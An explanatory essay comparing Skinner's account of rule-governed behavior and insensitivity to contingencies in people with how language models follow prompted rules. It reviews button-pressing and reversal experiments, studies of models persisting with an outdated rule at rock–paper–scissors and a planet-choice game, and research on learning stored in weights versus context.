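# Disanalogies between human rule-governed behavior and instruction following in language models

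## Rule-governed behavior in people and instruction following in language models

Rule-governed behavior is behavior controlled by a statement, as when someone cooks a dish by following a recipe instead of learning by trial and error. The term comes from behavior analysis, the school of psychology founded by B. F. Skinner, which explains what people and animals do by their past interactions with the environment. Behavior analysts have long studied a drawback of rules called insensitivity to contingencies: people who are told how to earn a reward in an experiment often keep following the advice after it stops working. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also take instructions in ordinary language, and in 2026 two psychologists reported the same drawback in them. This raises the question of whether people and models follow instructions in the same way. Answering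 it requires knowing what behavior analysts mean by a rule and how a language model comes to follow one.

### Contingencies and rules

A contingency is the relation between a behavior and what follows it, such as "this button pays 70% of the time." Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, specified a contingency by the occasion for a response, the response and its consequence. For example, if a rat gets food for pressing a lever while a light is on, it later presses more often when the light is on. Reinforcement is this kind of lasting change in how likely a behavior is, caused by the behavior's consequences, so a reward that doesn't change later behavior is not reinforcement.

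Much human behavior is fully formed the first time it occurs. David Palmer, in a foreword to a reprint of Skinner's 1969 book, gives the example of telephoning a plumber, which nobody learns to do by entering digits at random and keeping the ones that work. Skinner introduced the term "rule-governed behavior" for such cases in a 1966 essay on problem solving, which the book reprints with long notes. He contrasted it with contingency-shaped behavior, which a person learns from its consequences without a rule.

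Skinner used a city and its map to illustrate the difference between behavior shaped by experience and behavior that follows a rule. One newcomer wanders the city and comes to repeat the turnings that have brought her to the station. Another follows a route that a colleague has marked on a map and gets there on his first morning. The two look alike to an observer. Skinner distinguished four things: the streets, which reinforce some turnings; the walking that the streets shape; the map; and the walking that the map produces. He warned against assuming that the wanderer must have a map in her head. He also expected the two ways of walking to differ somewhere, because a map never describes a city completely. Maps and other rules are useful where learning from experience is dangerous or slow. *The Polish adaptation of the measurements of rule-governed behaviors* gives the examples of looking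 both ways before crossing a street and studying for a diploma that is years off.

A rule is a statement of what to do or of what follows from doing it, and an instruction is a rule that someone else supplies. "Turn left at the church" and "the left turn at the church leads to the station" are both rules. Skinner observed that orders tend to give way to descriptions. A craftsman begins by telling his apprentice what to do and may later get the same effect by explaining what will happen. AI researchers sometimes distinguish rules from instructions differently. *Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates instructions such as "do not repeat the secret key" from "inferential rules", which are abstract "if … then" statements that a model has to match to the case at hand. Both are rules in the behavior-analytic sense.

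Skinner argued that a rule is an object in the environment and does not by itself compel anyone to act on it, so its effect on behavior needs explaining. His explanation was that people follow rules because following similar ones has been reinforced. He called a rule advice when the reinforcement follows naturally from the action, as when the recommended route leads to the station, and a command when the person who gave the rule arranges the consequences. Rule-following is therefore a learned behavior with its own contingencies, which may continue to reinforce it after the contingency that the rule describes has changed. For example, a pupil can win approval for using the teacher's method even when the answer is wrong.

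### The standard experiment

Rules help while contingencies stay stable, but Skinner remarked that they may be more trouble than help when contingencies change and the rules do not. Experiments on people developed this remark into a line of research, and *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire* (Ruiz, García-Martín and colleagues, 2020) recounts how it began. With some experience, laboratory animals adjust when an experimenter changes the consequences of a response. Children too young to talk behaved much like the animals, but older participants behaved quite differently. Researchers suspected that the older participants were talking to themselves during the task and following rules they had made up. They therefore began giving rules to some participants and comparing them with participants who had received none.

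*The rule-based insensitivity effect*, a systematic review by Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), describes a typical design. Participants earn points by pressing the spacebar while a green square is on the screen. At first, fast pressing earns the points. The experimenter tells one group this and leaves the other to find out by trial and error. About halfway through, usually without any announcement, slow pressing starts to earn the points instead. If the instructed group then earns fewer points than the uninstructed group, the experimenter counts the difference as insensitivity. Other experiments offer a choice between two options and use a reversal, an unannounced swap that makes the better option the worse one.

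Insensitivity to contingencies means continuing to follow a rule after the outcomes that made it correct have changed, and persisting more than uninstructed learners do. The comparison is needed because anyone takes a few losing rounds to notice a change. In the studies whose results Kissi and colleagues could tally, instructed groups tended to stay with the old behavior more, but none of those studies had checked whether its uninstructed group was an adequate comparison. Those groups may have been inadequate because uninstructed participants can invent their own rules, the suspicion that started the research. Some of them may also never have discovered that fast pressing was rewarded. They would then have less to unlearn, so a better score after the switch is weak evidence that the rule harmed the instructed group.

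### Training and using a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Its input is a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* accordingly treats language models as conditional probability distributions, with the text they receive shaping their behavior. In symbols, the model computes

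p(next token | context; weights)

where the context is the text the model can read while producing an answer. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. A change in behavior can come from either side of the semicolon. Developers work on the weights, in roughly three stages.

Pretraining uses an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. At each position in the text, the training program computes a penalty of −log p(actual token), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The model takes no actions at this stage and so meets no consequences; its predictions come closer to what people wrote. The resulting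 model can continue almost any text, but it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Instruction tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller set of examples, each a request followed by a good reply. Afterwards, the likely continuation of a request is a reply that fulfills it.

In reinforcement learning the model produces answers of its own, and each answer gets a score. The score may come from a second model that developers have fitted to people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In a simple version of the method the weights move in proportion to

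(score − average score) × ∇ log p(answer | prompt)

where the second factor is the direction of change that would make this answer more probable. Answers that beat the average become likelier, and answers that fall short of it become less likely. Of everything in training, this comes closest to reinforcement as behavior analysts define it, because the model's own output has a consequence and the consequence leaves a lasting change in probability.

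A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but its context changes. The context holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, tool results, the model's earlier replies, and any reasoning text, which the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. If a user reports that the model's last choice lost a point, the report becomes part of the context and may well change the next choice, but it doesn't change the weights. An episode is one conversation or task, starting from an empty context. The report is lost when the episode ends, unless the developer has built a way to carry notes forward.

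### Looking alike and working alike

A prompt resembles a rule, reinforcement learning resembles shaping by consequences, and a model that keeps following its prompt after the payoffs have changed seems insensitive to contingencies. Because of these similarities, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, ran the standard experiment on four language models. In each round, the model chose which of two opponents to face at rock–paper–scissors. One opponent gave it a 70% chance of winning for the first 40 rounds, and the other did for the next 40. Some prompts included a rule about the opponent who was easier to beat at the start, such as "Sam is not very good at this game." All four models showed insensitivity when given the rule, but to very different degrees.

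Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt's experiment could be taken to show either that language models behave like people or that the same process produces the behavior in both. In their abstract, they make the first, weaker claim, describing the pattern as "qualitatively resembling human rule-governed behavior." In their list of key findings, they go further and call insensitivity "not uniquely human but system-general." The experiment supports this if it means only that the pattern occurs in more than one kind of system. Showing a common process would require more evidence than a similar pattern of choices. Six years earlier, Ruiz and colleagues had described rule-governed behavior as exclusive to human beings. Both statements can be true if models share the pattern with people but not the process.

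Skinner compared a baseball outfielder running to catch a fly ball with a ship's commander steering to recover a satellite. Both are trying to get underneath a falling object, but catches and misses have shaped the outfielder's running, while the commander follows rules that someone has worked out from the available information. Skinner argued that behaviors that look alike but have different causes will not necessarily change in the same way when something else changes, for example under the influence of a drug. His argument suggests testing whether people and models share a process by varying the conditions and seeing whether their behavior changes in the same way.

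"Computers merely follow rules," Skinner wrote, adding that people sometimes do too. But the computers of 1969 ran programs, whose rules directly determined what the machine did. An instruction in a prompt is part of the model's input text, and it works because training has made compliance probable. In this respect, a language model is more like an apprentice who obeys because obeying has been rewarded than like the computer Skinner had in mind. The resemblance is partial, since a model's training is normally over before the user's first message arrives. Some of that training also doesn't count as shaping, because pretraining and instruction tuning consist largely of fitting the model to existing text, and Skinner classed a pattern to copy as a fragmentary rule.

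Research on people, together with Skinner's analysis, yields six predictions to try on models:

1. Instructed behavior resists changed outcomes more than uninstructed behavior does.
2. Behavior learned from outcomes alone stays sensitive to them.
3. Meeting contrary outcomes weakens a rule.
4. A rule leaves a bias after its withdrawal.
5. Rule-following fades when it stops paying.
6. Changing what a learner tells itself changes what it does.

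The spacebar design directly tests whether instructed behavior resists changes in contingencies, and Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz (2026), in *Rule-based insensitivity to contingencies according to self-reported generalized pliance/tracking*, found this resistance again in a recent group of participants. It is less certain that uninstructed behavior is sensitive to such changes. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* cites many experiments in which college students, responding at their own pace, were fairly insensitive to changes in the payoff schedule. Models may be similarly insensitive. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 on a two-option task with hidden reversals and report rigid adaptation. If models are slow to switch even without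 a rule, a rule accounts only for the extra delay.

Skinner expected people to rely less on rules as they gained experience. After enough successful and unsuccessful recoveries, the commander in his example might depart from some of the rules he started with. A rule may still leave a bias after the experimenter withdraws it, because people cannot unhear it and may go on repeating it to themselves. By contrast, deleting a rule and everything after it from a model's context restores the earlier context exactly.

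To illustrate how people stop following rules when doing so is no longer rewarded, *Follow, Flex, and Flout* (Stapleton, McCloskey and McHugh, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor who tells a patient to eat less sugar and then does not check for months. If only the doctor's approval supported the rule, the patient may abandon it soon after the visit. The prediction about what learners tell themselves stems from the original puzzle of participants who talked themselves through a task. Self-talk is hard to observe in people and harder to remove. Its nearest counterpart in a model is reasoning text, which an experimenter can switch off. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt ran their models both with and without extended reasoning.

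## What people and models do when a stated rule stops being true

Of the six predictions, only the first, that instructed behavior persists when outcomes change, has been tested in nearly the same way on people and models. The human evidence is older and consistent in direction, though weaker than its reputation suggests. The evidence from models is recent and varies widely across models.

### Evidence from people

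When an instruction is correct, following it and responding to rewards produce the same behavior, so an observer can't tell them apart. Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986), in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, separated them by stopping the rewards. Fifty-five college students pressed a button for two 32-minute sessions under two alternating schedules. On the fast schedule, every eighteenth press earned a reward. On the slow schedule, a press earned a reward only if at least six seconds had passed since the previous one. No single speed suits both schedules. Pressing three times a second would earn a reward every six seconds on the fast schedule and none on the slow one. Pressing once every six seconds would earn a reward every six seconds on the slow schedule, but only one every 108 seconds on the fast one.

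The experimenters told some students to press slowly, some to press rapidly and some to do both, and they told others nothing about speed. In a third session, no press paid off. Students who had pressed at much the same speed on both schedules changed little. Among the students who had matched their speed to the schedules, only those whose instructions could not explain the match changed their pressing when the payoffs ended. For example, a student told only to press slowly who sped up on the fast schedule must have learned to do so in some other way. Students told to do both could look just as well adjusted for 64 minutes, earning payoffs throughout, and then carry on when the payoffs ended. Hayes and colleagues concluded that behavior under a rule may look sensitive to the payoffs, and keep earning them, without being controlled by them.

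Carrying on took these students some effort but lost them no rewards, since no other way of pressing would have earned any. A reversal is a harsher test because participants who continue the old behavior miss points that a different behavior would earn. Kissi and colleagues describe such a task, in which participants saw three identical characters, such as TTT, and chose the most similar of three other strings. Later, the least similar string earned the points instead. Every correct choice earned points, so a single missing point contradicted the rule. In most of the studies they reviewed, only some correct responses were rewarded, which gave participants a reason to wait before deciding that anything had changed.

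The search began with 1,464 records and ended with 21 studies, 20 of them relevant to whether adults in general show insensitivity. Only 11 of the 20 had an uninstructed group to compare with, and in all 11 the instructed group stayed closer to the old behavior after the change. If rules made no difference and each result were a coin toss, all 11 would go that way about once in 2,000 tries.

However, the tally records only the direction of each difference, and it includes differences too small to be statistically significant. It also covers only peer-reviewed articles in English. Kissi and colleagues therefore excluded 207 records, such as dissertations and conference papers, where studies that found no effect are more likely to appear. The reviewers call the evidence "preliminary", mainly because of the unchecked comparison groups.

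Private rules in those groups would probably make the effect look too small, since uninstructed people following the same rule as everyone else would also have been slow to change. Participants who never discovered which responses were rewarded would make it look too large. One can be fairly confident that instructed people persist more, but much less confident about how much more without knowing how common each problem was.

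People who persist in this way may still care about the points. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz selected participants partly by their self-reported pliance, the tendency to follow rules to win other people's approval. Those who scored high were more motivated both to follow the rules and to earn points.

### Four models at rock–paper–scissors

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt tested four of the leading models in January 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model played four versions of the game against Sam and Alex, whose odds swapped after round 40. The versions differed in whether they included the sentence about an opponent's skill and whether extended reasoning was on.

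When the prompt included the rule, GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast showed what the researchers call "near-complete rigidity". Gemini 3 Flash was more responsive to the swap, and Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. The researchers still count all four models as insensitive, which makes sense if the rule slowed Claude only a little. Extended reasoning did little to reduce the rule's effect, and its results varied by model.

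The payoffs make it possible to work out what rigidity costs. In the first block, a round against the easier opponent, say Sam, gave a 70% chance of a win, 15% of a tie and 15% of a loss. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt describe the second block as a reversal of these probabilities. If that means that the harder opponent gave 15% wins, 15% ties and 70% losses, the expected number of wins is as follows:

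| Strategy | First 40 rounds | Last 40 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose Sam | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Choose at random | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Switch to Alex as soon as the odds change | 28 | 28 | 56 |

A player who stays with Sam wins 6 of the last 40 games, but switching at once would win 28. Over the whole game, never abandoning the rule does no better than tossing a coin.

Comparing scores can mislead, because the random player wins 11 more games than the loyal player in the second block without noticing the swap. If a model without the rule had failed to learn in the first block that Sam was easier to beat, it would look more flexible after the swap only because it had no preference for Sam to abandon. The same problem arises with the human participants who never discovered that fast pressing worked. A fair comparison needs a model without the rule that, by round 40, prefers Sam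 about as strongly as the model with the rule does.

### How much evidence it takes to overturn the rule

A player can't tell from one loss that Sam has become the harder opponent, since even an easy opponent wins sometimes. But the losses add up quickly. A loss is 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7, times as likely if Sam has become the harder opponent as it is if Sam is still the easier one. A win counts equally strongly the other way, and a tie counts for nothing. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence,

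odds that Sam is now harder = starting odds × 4.7^(losses − wins)

where the losses and wins are those since the suspected swap. Suppose that a player is 99% sure at the moment of the swap that Sam is still the easier opponent, so that the starting odds are 1 to 99. Three more losses than wins multiply those odds by about 100 and bring them to even. After the swap, each round against Sam produces on average 0.55 more losses than wins (0.70 minus 0.15), so a surplus of three takes between five and six rounds.

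Statisticians measure evidence in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds. Each round supplies about 0.55 × ln 4.7 = 0.85 nats, and overcoming odds of 99 to 1 takes ln 99 = 4.6. A player who gathered evidence for six rounds and then switched to Alex could expect about 25 wins in the second block, compared with 6 for a player who didn't switch.

By this calculation, a player would have to start out about 500 trillion to one in favor of the rule to stay with Sam through all 40 rounds. A statement about someone's skill at a children's game doesn't justify that much confidence. A more reasonable way to reach the same behavior is to assume that neither opponent's skill ever changes, and so to treat the first 40 rounds as evidence about the last 40. The first 40 supply about 34 nats of evidence in Sam's favor, which is the same 500 trillion to one, and it takes all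 40 rounds of the second block to cancel them. The rule matters little to a player who assumes this, since 99-to-1 odds in its favor would add only five or six rounds to the 40-round delay.

A model could therefore be almost completely rigid because it trusts the sentence too much or because it assumes that the game stays the same. Comparing the rule and no-rule conditions helps to separate these explanations, since a model that makes the assumption on its own should be rigid in both. The separation is incomplete, though, because the sentence could also lead a model to make that assumption. "Sam is not very good at this game" describes a lasting trait, and a reader might reasonably infer that Sam will still be bad at the game an hour later. A model that kept choosing Sam for this reason would be reasoning tolerably well from a bad premise. A warning in the prompt that the opponents' skill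 might change would test this.

### Models that persist without being given the answer

Wang and colleagues included such a warning in a different game and gave no hint about which option was better. In their prompt, the model was a space explorer choosing between two planets, E and V, for 250 trials. Each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. They told the model that the planet more likely to pay might change several times, and they listed every earlier choice and its outcome. The model had to answer with a single letter.

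The game had three hidden states. Planet E won 80% of the time and V 20%, or the reverse, or both won half the time. The state changed once at least seven of the model's last ten choices in it matched the target planet, and after 16 trials in any case. On the fixed schedule, the states followed one another in a set order. On the random schedule, either of the other two states could come next. Wang and colleagues ran each model 200 times on each schedule and used data from people as a reference:

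| Player | Schedule | Perseveration (choices) | Losses followed by a switch | Expected coins lost after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 7.3 | 24% | 459 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 10.9 | 21% | 369 |
| Gemini-3 | Fixed | 7.2 | 24% | 403 |
| Gemini-3 | Random | 10.1 | 21% | 317 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 19.6 | 4% | 812 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 27.4 | 4% | 460 |
| People | Reference data | 2.9 | 50% | 354 |

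People kept choosing the old best planet about 3 times in a row after it stopped being the best, compared with 7 to 11 times for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 and far more for DeepSeek-V3.2. A calculation like the one for rock–paper–scissors gives a sensible delay close to the human figure. Each loss shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so two more losses than wins offset odds of 16 to 1 against a change. When the planets swap completely, reaching that margin takes a little over three trials on average. Someone who had learned that states never last longer than 16 trials would have little reason to wait for more evidence.

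The longest figures are hard to take literally for two reasons. Since a state lasts at most 16 trials, DeepSeek's averages of 20 and 27 must include runs that continued past a further change, possibly into a state where the old planet was the better one again. On the random schedule, a 50–50 state can also lead back to the state before it, so that the old best planet is still the best. The scoring formula, as Wang and colleagues print it, counts correct choices of that planet as perseveration, and the transition probabilities imply that this would affect a quarter of the scored blocks. Wang and colleagues found it striking that random changes lengthened perseveration while also raising the models' winnings, and they suggest that the models respond to unpredictability by sticking with their earlier choices. Some of the increase may come from the formula. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 still persevered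 for more than seven trials on the fixed schedule, which doesn't have this problem.

People and the better models differ much less in the last column than in perseveration. After a change, people lost an expected 354 coins and Gemini-3 lost 403 on the fixed schedule. People abandoned a planet after half of their losses, which gets them away from a bad planet quickly but also makes them leave a good one after ordinary bad luck. The human figures also aren't divided by schedule, so they are a rough guide and not a matched control group.

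DeepSeek had more serious trouble, winning 84 of 250 trials on the fixed schedule, when tossing a coin would have won about 125. The design partly explains the low score, because a favorable state ends soon after a player settles on the right planet, while an unfavorable one runs for the full 16 trials.

### Different routes to the same persistence

Wang and colleagues also fitted an equation to the choices, to describe how strongly wins and losses moved them. The equation gives each planet a value, Q, and updates the value of the chosen planet after each outcome:

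new Q = old Q + η × (outcome − old Q)

The outcome is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The learning rate η lies between 0, where outcomes have no effect, and 1, where only the latest outcome counts. Wins and losses have separate learning rates. Another parameter, β, measures how reliably the player picks the planet with the higher value.

DeepSeek's learning rate for losses was only about 0.03, so a loss barely lowered the value of the planet that produced it. Gemini-3 gave wins and losses almost equal weight, with rates of about 0.25 and 0.26. It persisted because its high β, between 7 and 9, made it choose the higher-valued planet very consistently, even when the values were close. GPT-5.2 fell between the two, with a rate of about 0.2 for wins and 0.12 for losses. The human rates were 0.94 for wins and 0.76 for losses, with a β of 1.3.

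A model's weights don't change during the task, so its "learning rates" describe how its choices respond to the outcomes accumulating in its context. Wang and colleagues warn against reading these rates as literal psychological quantities, and the estimates changed considerably under a second version of the equation. In that version, each outcome also moves the unchosen planet's value in the opposite direction, so a win for one planet counts against the other. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, the unchosen planet's value moved at 71% to 88% of the rate of the chosen planet's, compared with 40% for people.

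Even with those reservations, the fits weaken any argument that similar behavior implies a similar process. DeepSeek and Gemini-3 are both language models that persist after a reversal, yet fitting the same equation to each gives quite different parameter values. A person and a model that both stay with Sam could differ at least as much.

### What the rule adds

A model that is slow to change without a rule will also be slow with one, so the rule can't explain all the time a model stays with the old option. Both experiments on models tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but they differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of the rule. GPT-5.2 took seven to eleven trials to leave a planet without a rule, and it almost never left Sam with one. However, Wang and colleagues warned their models about changes and made the changes frequent, whereas the opponents in rock–paper–scissors stayed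 the same for 40 rounds, long enough for any player to build up a strong preference. Even without the rule, GPT-5.2 might well take longer to leave Sam than it took to leave a planet.

On the planets task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 persevered for almost the same time on the fixed schedule, 7.3 and 7.2 choices. Given the rule about Sam, however, GPT-5.2 became almost completely rigid, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed comparatively responsive. If general slowness were the whole explanation, the two models should have reacted to the rule in much the same way. The difference suggests that GPT-5.2 gives a statement in its prompt more weight relative to the outcomes than Gemini 3 Flash does. Because the prompts and settings differed between tasks, confirming this would require running both tasks on the same models.

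People aren't always more flexible than models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a comparison of the two on a task in which completing a goal means filling a net. Earlier research had found that people stick with their current goal long after a different one has become the better choice. Here too, the models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B had about the same bias toward persisting as people did, while GPT-5 persisted more. When GPT-5 gave up a goal, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people, but it filled fewer nets because it switched late.

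Developers have released newer models since these experiments, and the results may not hold for them. Even four leading models from the same month ranged from nearly rigid to flexible, so there is little support for any general claim about how language models treat an outdated rule.

### No model is uninstructed

Insensitivity is defined by comparison with learners who had no rule, and it is not obvious what would count as such a learner among language models. Wang and colleagues did not tell the models which planet was better, but their prompt still set the goal, named the options and warned of changes. That warning is itself a true rule, so the models that persevered failed to make full use of an accurate instruction rather than clinging to a false one. Removing the warning would not produce an uninstructed model, because without some text explaining the game, the model has no task.

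Human control groups have the same limitation in a milder form. The uninstructed students in the button-pressing experiment were not told how fast to press, but somebody had presumably told them that they were in an experiment and that there was a button. "Uninstructed" in this research means lacking one particular rule, so an experiment can measure only the effect of adding that rule to the other information the learner has.

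For that narrower purpose, models are better subjects than people. An experimenter can stop a game at round 40, with Sam ahead, and continue it from the same record of choices and outcomes, with or without the sentence about Sam. Both versions would then contain the same evidence in Sam's favor, which removes the worry that the model without the rule had less to unlearn. Repeating the continuation many times would show how many rounds of contrary outcomes it takes to offset the sentence. A person can't return to round 40 and play on without having heard the rule.

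Even with the sentence deleted, a model still has a learning history. Behavior analysts could compare instructed adults with laboratory animals and with children too young to talk, neither of whom had any rules to follow. Language models offer no such comparison, because a model that can read the description of the game has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. It starts the first round with whatever habits of choosing, persisting and complying it learned in training.

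## Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A model's weights hold the habits it brings to its first round, and its context holds what it picks up during the game. These two kinds of learning might seem to match the behavior analysts' two kinds of behavior. Behavior that depends on the context would be rule-governed, because users put instructions there, and behavior that depends on the weights would be contingency-shaped, because rewards in training change them.

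The match fails because the two distinctions concern different things. Behavior analysts ask what controls a behavior, a rule or the person's own experience of the consequences. Machine-learning researchers ask where the information behind a behavior is held. Either kind of control can go with either location:

| | Held in the context | Held in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **A rule** | A prompt includes the sentence about Sam's lack of skill at rock–paper–scissors. | A developer trains a model on an announcement of what a programming command will now do. |
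| **Outcomes** | A prompt lists the planets a model has chosen so far and the coins it won or lost. | A developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers likelier. |

Researchers have studied both rules in the weights and outcomes in the context, two cases that are left out if we match rules with the context and outcomes with the weights. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) trained models on invented news items. One item announced that NumPy, a popular programming library, would accept the word "dim" wherever it accepted "axis". This is a rule in Skinner's sense because it describes what will happen if a programmer writes "dim". The researchers then asked what a line of code would do, without the announcement in the context. The planets game put outcomes in the context. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan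 and Lampinen (2026) put outcomes in the weights by rewarding Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for correct answers and adjusting its weights accordingly.

A model can also derive a rule from outcomes. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024) describes a prompt containing high-reward and low-reward examples and an instruction to put the better strategy into words. Human participants who talk themselves through an experiment may be doing much the same.

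Most behavior draws on both the weights and the context. The sentence about Sam is in the context, but the tendency to act on such sentences is in the weights. It therefore makes little sense to ask where a model's instruction following is stored, though one can ask where a particular piece of information is stored.

Much of what a model learns is facts or examples to copy, rather than rules or outcomes. Most experiments that compare learning in the weights with learning in the context use facts or examples, so they can't show how a rule competes with outcomes. They do show whether the same information has the same effect in both places.

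### Generalizing by rule or by example

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The test uses a small puzzle in which a red triangle and a red square are each called a "hib", a blue square is called a "fep", and the task is to name a blue triangle. Color alone explains all three names, so anyone who has noticed this will answer "fep". Someone who compares the blue triangle with each example will be torn, because it has the shape of a hib and the color of a fep.

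Chan and colleagues called the first way of answering rule-based and the second exemplar-based. "Rule" here means a simple regularity, which nobody has to state. An animal that had learned to respond only to color would count as rule-based even if it had never heard a rule, so rule-based generalization differs from rule-governed behavior.

The researchers first trained small transformers on strings of numbers that stood in for colors and shapes. To test learning in the weights, they kept each name fixed throughout training and made the context useless. These networks always followed the rule. To test learning in the context, they trained other networks on sequences that reassigned the names every time, so the networks could find a name only by looking at the examples in the sequence. Given the puzzle, these networks chose the two names equally often. The networks therefore behaved as if following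 a rule when they learned in the weights, and compared individual cases when they learned in the context.

A language model with 70 billion weights behaved differently when Chan and colleagues gave it the puzzle in words. In a control version that left out the red square, so that neither color nor shape was the better guide, the model leaned toward color. Adding an example that made one feature predictive shifted its answers toward that feature, whether it was color or shape, so its use of the context was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion weights showed less of this effect, and one with 1 billion showed essentially none. The researchers did not test these models' learning in the weights, which would have required retraining them on controlled data.

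In a further experiment, a small transformer trained on sequences in which the rule always gave the right answer also followed the rule from context. The language models of 2022 are long out of date, but this result still counts against tying either the weights or the context to one style of generalization, because how a network uses its context depends on its training.

### The same facts in two places

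Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of new material. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either by fine-tuning or by putting them in the prompt. They then asked it about things the facts implied but did not state. In one test, the training texts always gave a fictional celebrity's name before the description, and the model had to name the celebrity from the description.

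| Material | Amount | After fine-tuning | With the material in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, to be named from descriptions | 3,600 training examples | Near zero | Near perfect |
| Comparisons of made-up things, to be reversed | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Worse than in context | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Pairs of statements with a conclusion to draw | 69 examples | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
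| A made-up system of 110 categories | 2,200 short documents | Above chance on reversals | Better overall, but little better on categories introduced by a single fact |

The model scored near zero, although guessing among the four names would have got about a quarter right. Some of the wrong names had followed their descriptions in training, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever description it was given. It had learned which names tend to come after descriptions, and this pushed its score below chance.

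The advantage of context has limits. On some tests, including drawing conclusions from pairs of statements, a smaller version of the model did worse with the material in context than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered the in-context score considerably. However, for the largest sets the researchers put only one document in eight into the prompt, which if anything put learning in context at a disadvantage.

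Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, suggest why facts in the weights are less flexible than facts in the context. Training a model to answer "Aristotle" when asked whom Plato taught improves that answer, but it doesn't train the model to answer "Plato" when asked who taught Aristotle. If the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the context, the model can work out either answer. The researchers also trained small transformers on made-up codes. The networks could recite a code from memory and could use it when its definition was in the context. They scored close to zero when they had to rely on memory to use parts of a code they had never practiced using.

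Developers can narrow the gap by doing some of the inference in advance. When Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model write out the implications of the facts and added them to the training data, fine-tuning often did better than in-context learning. The model may still lack a single, flexible grasp of each fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied other training methods that fix the failure to reverse facts, and found signs that the resulting models store the two directions separately.

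Reasoning text also helps by bringing facts from the weights into the context. Chaudhry and colleagues used rewards to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. When asked who had swum with a mythical Kraken, their model went through the celebrities it had learned about, recalled what each was known for and checked it against the question. On problems that required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. On pure reversals like the Kraken question, it remained well below that level, partly because it often made mistakes when checking.

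Learning in the weights, or fine-tuning, is better for some purposes. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models by showing them strings of symbols. Fine-tuned models were generally better than models learning in context at telling new, grammatical strings from faulty ones. When the test language differed from the training language, the two methods did equally well. In-context learning seems to work better when a model must draw consequences from a few statements, and fine-tuning when it must learn a pattern from many examples.

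Applying a rule requires drawing consequences from it, so it should matter whether the rule is in the model's prompt or its weights. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, models with at least 3 billion weights answered questions about the news items well when the items were in the prompt, but poorly after plain fine-tuning on them. A prompt that calls Sam a weak player should therefore affect a wider range of choices than the same sentence in a training text. This wider effect wouldn't show how long the model would keep following the rule when outcomes contradict it.

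### People and transformers on the same task

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared the two kinds of learning in transformers and in 530 people. In each round, a participant saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the middle picture, and the right digit was three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this. They learned from feedback and could succeed either by discovering the three-step rule or by memorizing a digit for each picture.

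The experimenters varied how often pictures came back, from a new picture in each of the 150 training rounds to a single picture in 139 of them. All groups did about equally well by the end of training, with an average of 86% correct. The experimenters then tested them without feedback on new pictures, which could be solved only with the rule, and on familiar pictures without a copy in the ring, which could be solved only from memory.

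| Participants' training | Correct on new pictures | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| A new picture every round | 86% | 7% |
| Mostly one picture | 17% | 97% |

Guessing would give about 10%. Small transformers trained on an equivalent task produced nearly the same pattern. Both people and networks shifted from one strategy to the other at about the same degree of repetition. As with the students who pressed buttons under two schedules, good performance in training did not reveal what was controlling the behavior.

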